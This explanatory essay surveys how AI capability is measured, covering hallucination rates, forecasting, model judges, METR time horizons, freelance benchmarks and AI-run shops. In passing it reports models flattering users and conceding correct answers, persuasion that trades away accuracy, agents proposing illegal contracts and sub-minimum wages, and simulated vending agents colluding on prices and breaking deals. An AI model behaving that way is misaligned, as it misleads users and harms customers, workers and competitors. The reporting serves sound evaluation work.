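A low rate does not show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%. Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. When it does not know an answer, it therefore guesses about as readily as GPT-6.2 Astra, but it lacks the answer to fewer questions.

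Knowing when to decline is a rough form of calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred claims, about 80 of them will be true. Whether a model should guess depends on how people score it. If a right answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one and declining scores zero, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so guessing helps only when p is above one half. If wrong answers lose no points, guessing always helps. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page for the firm's overall ranking, gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%, so a developer gains more in that ranking by adding knowledge than by adding caution.

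Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% in September 2026, then 2% a few hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance. Rates of 2% and 59% for closely related models evidently measure different things. The AA-Omniscience figures also come from models without a search tool. An agent could easily correct many of the wrong answers by looking them up, provided it identified which answers needed checking.

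### Forecasting

Nobody can look up the answer to a question about next month. Researchers therefore ask for a probability and wait. The most common way to mark the result is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a pump's new coupling will fail within a year:

- The coupling fails: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
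- The coupling lasts: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. If the true chance of the event is q, a forecast of p gets an average score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is the uncertainty of the event, which no forecaster can avoid. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster does best by giving an honest probability.

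The latest comparison with experts was nearly a tie. In the summer 2026 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, on a head-to-head scale where zero means equal performance. Wilson (2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, so chance alone would usually produce a gap at least this large between two equally good teams. The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so the near tie holds only for the best systems.

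ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced in July 2026 that several systems' performance was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

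Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but its main objection is sound. The human forecasts dated from July 2024, and the people who made them had worked largely alone with little chance to revise. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their forecasts, and teams tend to beat individuals. The institute had warned that its comparison was becoming less reliable as it aged, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. The Metaculus result does not rely on old human forecasts, because people and bots forecast in the same season.

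Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market forecasts. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters see the current price, which is already a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, calculates how well a system would score by copying. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index, (1 − √Brier) × 100, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

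| Forecaster, on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, without the price | 51.5 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The baseline models lack the tools of the best systems, so their score of 51.5 is probably weak evidence of what Cassi's system could do without a price. The superforecasters also saw the prices.

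A system that relies on the market will also share its mistakes. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, in which an AI system did only as well as the market. The system cited market trackers as a main source in its explanations. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, superforecasters were certain it would, while the market put the probability in the low 90s and the AI's forecast dipped below 90%.

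In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) believes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. He considers conditional questions an open problem, such as how one party winning an election would change the chance of a stock market crash. These are harder to score because if the condition isn't met, nobody learns what would have happened.

### Contested arguments

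Some questions have no answer key, such as which of two essays argues better or who was in the wrong in a quarrel. Developers still use models to judge such work. Artificial Analysis, for example, has a model grade answers about long documents against a list of criteria. Researchers can't mark these verdicts right or wrong, but they can test whether a verdict changes for reasons that shouldn't matter.

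One such reason is the order of the options, which also affected GPT-4's comparisons of stories. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, showed models two answers to a question and asked which was better, then swapped the answers and asked again. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude v1 in 24%. This was a hard test because the answers were deliberately close in quality. On more ordinary comparisons, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81%.

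Models also tend to prefer their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), models scored summaries of news articles, and the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text, the preference grew as recognition improved, which suggests that recognition is at least part of the cause. A model's approval of its own work is therefore weaker evidence than approval from a different model.

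A third influence is the user's opinion. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned a correct answer and asked whether the model was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers also found that the people whose ratings developers use in training tend to favour responses that match their own views. Models may have learned to agree with users because agreement earned good ratings.

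Later models also flatter users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better.

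All these judges are at least a year old, and the order and self-preference tests used models from around 2023, so the exact figures are poor evidence about GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2. The tests are still worth running, since anyone can swap two answers or hide who wrote them. But a judge can pass them by being consistent and still give wrong verdicts.

The evidence is better on whether models can win an argument. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims as true.

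However, models can argue either side. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues assigned 900 people to debate a person or GPT-4, with topics and sides chosen at random. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than in debates between people. Without that information, GPT-4 did about as well as a human debater. Because GPT-4's side was assigned at random, its success cannot have depended on being right.

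*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. Special training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changes to the instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most heavily optimised system shifted opinions by 15.9 percentage points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims in a conversation, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

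These shifts occurred in people who had agreed to talk to a model for a study, and would probably be smaller in busy strangers. They still show that the persuasiveness of a model's argument is very weak evidence that it is correct.

### Do models reason best where checking is cheap?

Proof fits the claim well, for two reasons. A program can check millions of proofs, so developers can train a model on the results without paying people to read its work. A checker also helps after training, because the model can keep trying until a proof passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, 300 attempts give a 95% chance. Without a checker, someone would have to find the roughly three correct proofs among the 300. Some of the mathematical skill that people credit to a model therefore comes from the model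 and the checker together.

The other results do not fit this pattern as well. Facts are easy to check, yet some leading models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, guess at half or more of the questions they cannot answer. The best systems are roughly level with professionals at forecasting, even though forecasts take weeks or months to check. A likely explanation is that past events provide many questions with known answers, and that the Brier score penalises false confidence. Many tests of factual knowledge have rewarded lucky guesses without penalising wrong ones.

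When an argument is contested, a developer can easily measure whether people liked an answer or changed their minds, but not whether the argument was sound. Models that learn from these reactions become agreeable and persuasive. Easy checks help as long as they measure what people want from the model.

Physical work often lacks such a check, since a pump with misaligned shafts may run well on the day of the repair. Most repairs also involve a single pump that people need that day. An agent can't make 300 attempts and keep the best one, because each bad attempt may destroy a coupling or damage the motor. Repeated attempts are useful again when each trial is small and disposable, as when GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory tested thousands of protein mixtures.

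When an agent has no quick way to check a plan, both the agent and its supervisor have to rely on the agent's judgement. A caretaker who asks a model whether a plan is safe may get a persuasive answer, but the model might have defended the opposite plan just as well. If he says he would rather not shut off the water, the model may agree with him. It would be more useful to ask for the probability that the pump will fail under each plan and to record the results, though the record will cover only the plans he carries out.

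## Does good reasoning turn into finished work on a computer?

Good reasoning should be easiest to put to use on a computer, where an agent can read the screen, undo most mistakes and run a program to check its work. It can't count on being able to do any of that when repairing a broken pump. But even on a computer, editing a video or rebuilding a set of accounts takes hundreds of actions, so a model that is nearly always right about the next one can still deliver something unusable.

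### Small errors over many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a 69-step job. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing a 693-step job. Making a tenth as many errors therefore allows jobs ten times as long, although a test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points. This is one reason agents can improve quickly while scores on short tests barely change.

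The formula treats every error as fatal, which is too pessimistic for work on a computer. Suppose an agent makes an error on a share e of its steps, and notices and repairs a share r of those errors. Its chance of getting through n steps is then (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ. With an error on 1% of steps and a job of 100 steps:

- It repairs nothing: 37%.
- It repairs half its errors: 61%.
- It repairs nine in ten: 90%.

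An agent that catches and fixes nine in ten of its errors is as likely to finish a task as one that makes a tenth as many, and fixing errors is often easier than avoiding them. A coding agent, for example, can run its program and read the error message. But checking can also introduce errors. If the agent that fixes nine in ten errors also wrongly "corrects" something on 0.2% of its steps, and never notices, its chance of finishing drops from 90% to 74%. Some errors can't be repaired, such as an email that has already gone to the wrong customer.

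Real errors are not independent either. An agent that misreads its instructions at the third step may carry out the remaining 97 steps perfectly and still produce the wrong thing. If such misunderstandings cause most failures, the length of a job matters less than the formula suggests.

### METR's time horizon

Steps are hard to count, so METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable times. AI agents attempt each task several times, and each attempt either passes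 or fails. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar problems.

METR fits a curve to these results, which one can write as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, P(t) is the agent's chance of success, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the curve passes through 80%.

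A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. An agent is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it can do. The human times come from people who start without knowing the project, so an experienced employee might finish a "two-hour" task in much less time.

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. It has grown faster since. The figures below for o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform*, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, and the figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

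| Model | When METR published it | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h |

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was far too low. She warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had too few tasks that the best models failed. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

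The 80% horizons are much shorter. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, up from 20 minutes for o3. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. That number comes from converting a general index of benchmark scores into METR's units, not from running agents on tasks of that length. It is probably too high, because it would mean that the 80% horizon doubled six times in about 13 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a much slower rate for METR's plot, one doubling every four months.

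The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were systematically fast or slow, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

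Equal steps on METR's scale may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The growth since early 2025 has been in the harder range.

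### Is the failure rate constant?

The simplest theory of long tasks is that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of work. If that risk is λ, the chance of surviving a task of length t is e^(−λt), which is the continuous version of pⁿ. The horizon at success rate q is then −ln(q)/λ, and λ cancels when one horizon is divided by another:

- 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32, or about a third.
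- 99% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.0145, or about a seventieth.

An agent that completes 12-hour tasks 50% of the time would complete tasks of almost four hours 80% of the time, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of ten minutes.

GPT-5 did worse than a constant failure rate predicts. Given its 50% horizon of 137 minutes, its 80% horizon should have been 44 minutes, but it was 25, or 0.18 times the 50% horizon. METR's curve can match that ratio because b is free to vary, and here b is about 0.8. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about half a minute, compared with two minutes under a constant failure rate. METR does not report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

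The theory fails because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under a constant failure rate, it would have had roughly the same chance on all of them. The 80% horizon is lower because agents fail some hard tasks even when they are short. According to a comment on the Opus 4.5 forum post, that model solved about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting 4 to 16 hours. With so few long tasks in the suite, this may be mostly chance, but it is hard to reconcile with a constant failure rate.

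Retrying a task therefore helps less than it would if an agent's attempts were independent. A retry can succeed on tasks the agent sometimes completes, but not on those it always fails. A record of which jobs an agent has done well is also more useful to its users than its average score.

### The Remote Labor Index

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores them. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work and relies on human judges. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 real projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including software, design, architecture, data analysis, game development and video animation. Professionals had spent more than 6,000 hours on them. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance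 jobs* gives the projects' combined value as $144,000 and the number of freelancers as 358. The average project therefore took about 25 hours and cost $600.

An agent does each project from start to finish. Evaluators at the Center for AI Safety then compare its work with the paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects where they rate the agent's work at least as good. One serious error, such as a broken scene in an otherwise excellent animation, can therefore make the whole project count as a failure.

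In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* provides the figures below from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) provides the latest ones. The last column shows each rate as a number of projects.

| System | Automation rate (%) | Projects out of 240 |
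|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 21 | about 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21 | about 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 41.3 | 99 |

The Decoder reports a trivially different figure for Fable 5, 16.1%. The rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, and more than doubled between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. The increase is not due to better models alone, because the Center for AI Safety also gave GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 a stronger harness than earlier systems had.

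An agent with a 41.3% success rate still fails more often than it succeeds, but it can be worth trying. Suppose a client runs the agent first, has someone review the result, and hires a freelancer for $600 if it isn't good enough. The client saves money on average if the agent and the review together cost less than the success rate times $600. That limit was $15 when the success rate was 2.5%, which would pay for very little review, and it is $248 at 41.3%. This calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises bad work and that a failed attempt is worthless, though a freelancer could often reuse part of it.

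The projects are also self-contained. A freelancer normally has to find out what the client wants and then deal with the client changing her mind. The index leaves out that part of the work.

### Operating software

Agents scored lower in mid-2026 on tests that required them to work through other people's software. LLM Stats' *AutomationBench* describes a benchmark of business workflows in which an agent has to use several tools in the right order. Claude Fable 5, the only model the site lists, scored 17.4%. An agent can score this low even if it gets most steps right. If a workflow had ten independent steps that all had to go right, an agent that got each step right 84% of the time would finish 17% of the workflows.

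Fable 5 also shows that a model can lead a ranking without being able to do the hardest work. Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE's Hardest Tier* reports that the model came first, ahead of GPT-5.5, on Agent Arena, which ranks agents on long tasks from real use. But it passed no tasks in the top tier of ALE, an exam for agents that operate computers. A ranking only shows how agents compare with each other, so users need to look at pass rates too. The ALE result may already be out of date, given how much better Fable 5.2 did on the Remote Labor Index.

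### Do reasoning scores predict agent scores?

Scores on reasoning tests and computer tasks rise together over several years, but mostly because newer models are better at nearly everything. Almost any two tests would correlate highly across models from 2023 to 2026. The link is much weaker among models of about the same age, which is a more informative comparison.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are almost equal on the ARC-AGI-3 games when they can use their own memory features, but Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many projects as Astra on the Remote Labor Index. This is partly because both models score near the top of ARC-AGI-3, where the test can no longer measure a difference between them. Freelance projects also need skills that the games don't, such as producing a clean drawing or noticing that a video looks wrong.

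Scores can also differ between kinds of agent work. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, yet it completed only 4% of the freelance projects. The longer average length of the freelance projects explains only part of this difference. If length were all that mattered and the failure rate were constant, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would finish about 24% of 25-hour projects. The type of work and how it was judged must account for much of the rest.

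A low reasoning score is still informative, because a model that can't work out what to do is unlikely to do it. But the leading models all reason well, so their reasoning scores are little help in choosing one for a particular job. A small trial on similar work would be more useful.

### How far do the benchmarks flatter agents?

METR accepts much of the criticism of its time horizons. It writes that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear instructions and definite criteria for success, and that agents did worse on its messier tasks. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR thought the model probably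 could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

Automatic scoring is a more serious problem, because a program checks only what someone thought to test. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), an unsigned summary, reports that software project maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark. They objected to the quality of the code and to violations of their projects' conventions. A time horizon based on what maintainers would accept would therefore be shorter.

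Developers also train models heavily on tasks that a program can score, so agents may look best on tasks of that kind. Work that depends on judgement is an obvious check. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. However, METR rated Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

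The Remote Labor Index is the best reply to all three criticisms. People judge the work, the projects came from paying clients, and much of the work is not programming. Scores started far lower than on METR's tasks, as the critics would expect, but they have risen very quickly. METR also found exponential growth in other fields, from different starting points. Clean benchmarks probably overstate by a wide margin what agents can do today, but the improvement they show is probably real.

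In November 2026, OpenAI published results for tasks that its own researchers had given to agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Coding is supposed to be what agents do best, so a task's category is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it.

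Naam used the results from OpenAI and similar ones from Google to dispute forecasts based on METR's chart. For the same models, he calculates that the 80%-success horizon implied by benchmark scores is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. His figure of 26.7 hours for September's best models is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the horizon on real work at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

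Naam's comparison exaggerates the problem in one respect, because his benchmark figures come from the index conversion and are probably too high. He also discusses the objection that some of the tasks are impossible, which matters a great deal for the 80% horizon. If 15% of employees' requests can't be done as written, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible at every length, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible tasks. For real work it is a respectable two or three hours, roughly, based on 46% success on tasks of two to four hours.

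Both numbers can be true of the same agents. An agent may be useful on a job of several hours if someone can review each result, but it should get jobs of a few minutes if it needs to be right four times in five.

### From benchmark gains to productivity

The most direct evidence on whether better agents make people more productive comes from randomised experiments. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same script, which gives a model additional training, run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast.

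Fable 5 had completed nearly four times as many freelance projects as Opus 4.6 on the benchmark. The experiment also showed a productivity gain, but a smaller one. This is roughly as expected when a person works alongside the agent, since the person can fix the weaker model's failures. The experiment was a pilot with a single task, which had a number that everyone could measure and improve. It also compared only the two models, so it does not show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

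Evidence from inside the companies is broader but harder to interpret. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind those measures, because research has many other bottlenecks. A simple formula shows why. If agents speed up a share f of the work by a factor s, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

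1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If half of a researcher's work becomes ten times faster, the whole job becomes 1.8 times faster. Even if that half took no time, the job would only be twice as fast. Agents can also be expensive. Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for a single researcher.

METR has also estimated the effect on progress in AI itself. It found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't properly examine the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*,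 2026). The doubling is also partly a rise in benchmark scores, so it can't show whether such scores carry over to other work.

AI research is also unusually well suited to agents. Researchers know what agents are good at, most of the work is already on a computer, and employers can pay for a lot of computing. Even so, OpenAI says people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Agents have taken over more of the work between these decisions than of the decision-making itself.

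## What happens when AI agents are given money, accounts and people to direct?

Agents can fail most benchmarks without losing anyone's money. Since 2025, a few companies have also let agents run small businesses with real stock, customers and sometimes employees. Only a handful of these businesses exist, and they have often lost money, but they expose errors that a test on a computer can miss, such as ordering eggs for a café that has no stove.

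### A shop in a lunchroom

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The experiment was called Project Vend. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, a messaging service. It could also search the web, keep notes and request physical work through an email tool that reached only Andon Labs. Andon Labs staff came in to restock the fridge. The company also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the model.

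Claudius did some of the job well. It quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods when someone asked for a brand of chocolate milk, and it refused requests for harmful substances. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, it only said it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, other people wanted metal cubes too. Claudius bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused its steepest loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

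Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item. It could also check prices and delivery times in a browser, keep records of customers and orders, and collect payment before ordering. A person still had to approve its purchases. Anthropic added one agent to design and order branded goods, and another, called Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive.

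The business did much better. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the shop gained a second machine in San Francisco and new ones in New York and London. One of the most effective changes was a simple rule that Claudius had to check the price and delivery time before quoting for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic.

The chief executive, Cash, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of a customer for every one it refused. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A supervising agent is a weak check if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it supervises.

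The results do not show how much of the improvement came from better models, because the tools and instructions changed along with the model, and customers had grown tired of pressing for discounts. People still did a lot of the work, including stocking the shelves, delivering goods and getting the agents out of bad deals.

Andon Labs was running similar machines elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines with more than $14,000 in sales and reports that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. By the end of 2025 the best models could run a vending machine at a profit, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Andon Labs.

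### A shop and a café with human staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two larger businesses. One is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles, prints and games. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, with instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras.

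The other business is Andon Café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona runs on Google's Gemini and human baristas make the coffee. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

Both businesses have lost money. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* put Andon Market's early losses at around $13,000. By September, only $60,000 of Luna's budget remained, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. In November, Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on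 most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

These losses are weak evidence of bad management. Andon Market's rent is $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day. If the shop keeps half of each sale after paying for the goods, it has to sell $500 a day to cover the rent, before paying for staff or the model. According to SFist (2026), the founders of Andon Labs did not expect the shop to be lucrative. A fair test would compare the AI with a human manager running a similar shop on the same budget. A café with fewer than ten purchases a day could not cover a human manager's salary either.

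Andon Market's way of selling things looks like a mistake, whoever chose it. SFGate's reporter wanted a can of Olipop soda, but the clerk was not allowed to sell it to him. The reporter had to order by telephone from Luna, which replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. He found this more trouble than ordering from a screen.

It is debatable how much of the shop Luna runs. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while the staff greet customers and fill the shelves. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the shop himself alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to look for something in the back because he does not want to leave the shop floor unattended. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when employees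 need time off.

### Where the agents went wrong

The clearest improvement has been in ordinary commercial judgement, such as charging more for an item than it cost. Simulations are better evidence for this than the shops, because every model faces the same task. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending business for a year and is scored on the money it has at the end. According to Epoch AI, the test includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, and the score is an average over five runs. In the original version of the test, Claude Opus 4 was the first model to beat the human baseline, in May 2025, and newer models have kept setting records.

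A model that makes more money can still have poor judgement in other respects. In Project Vend's second phase, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

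Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a simulation in which three newer models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, ran competing vending machines and could email each other. They began to coordinate their prices, which would be illegal for real competitors in the United States. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 made the most money, with an average final balance of $11,182.

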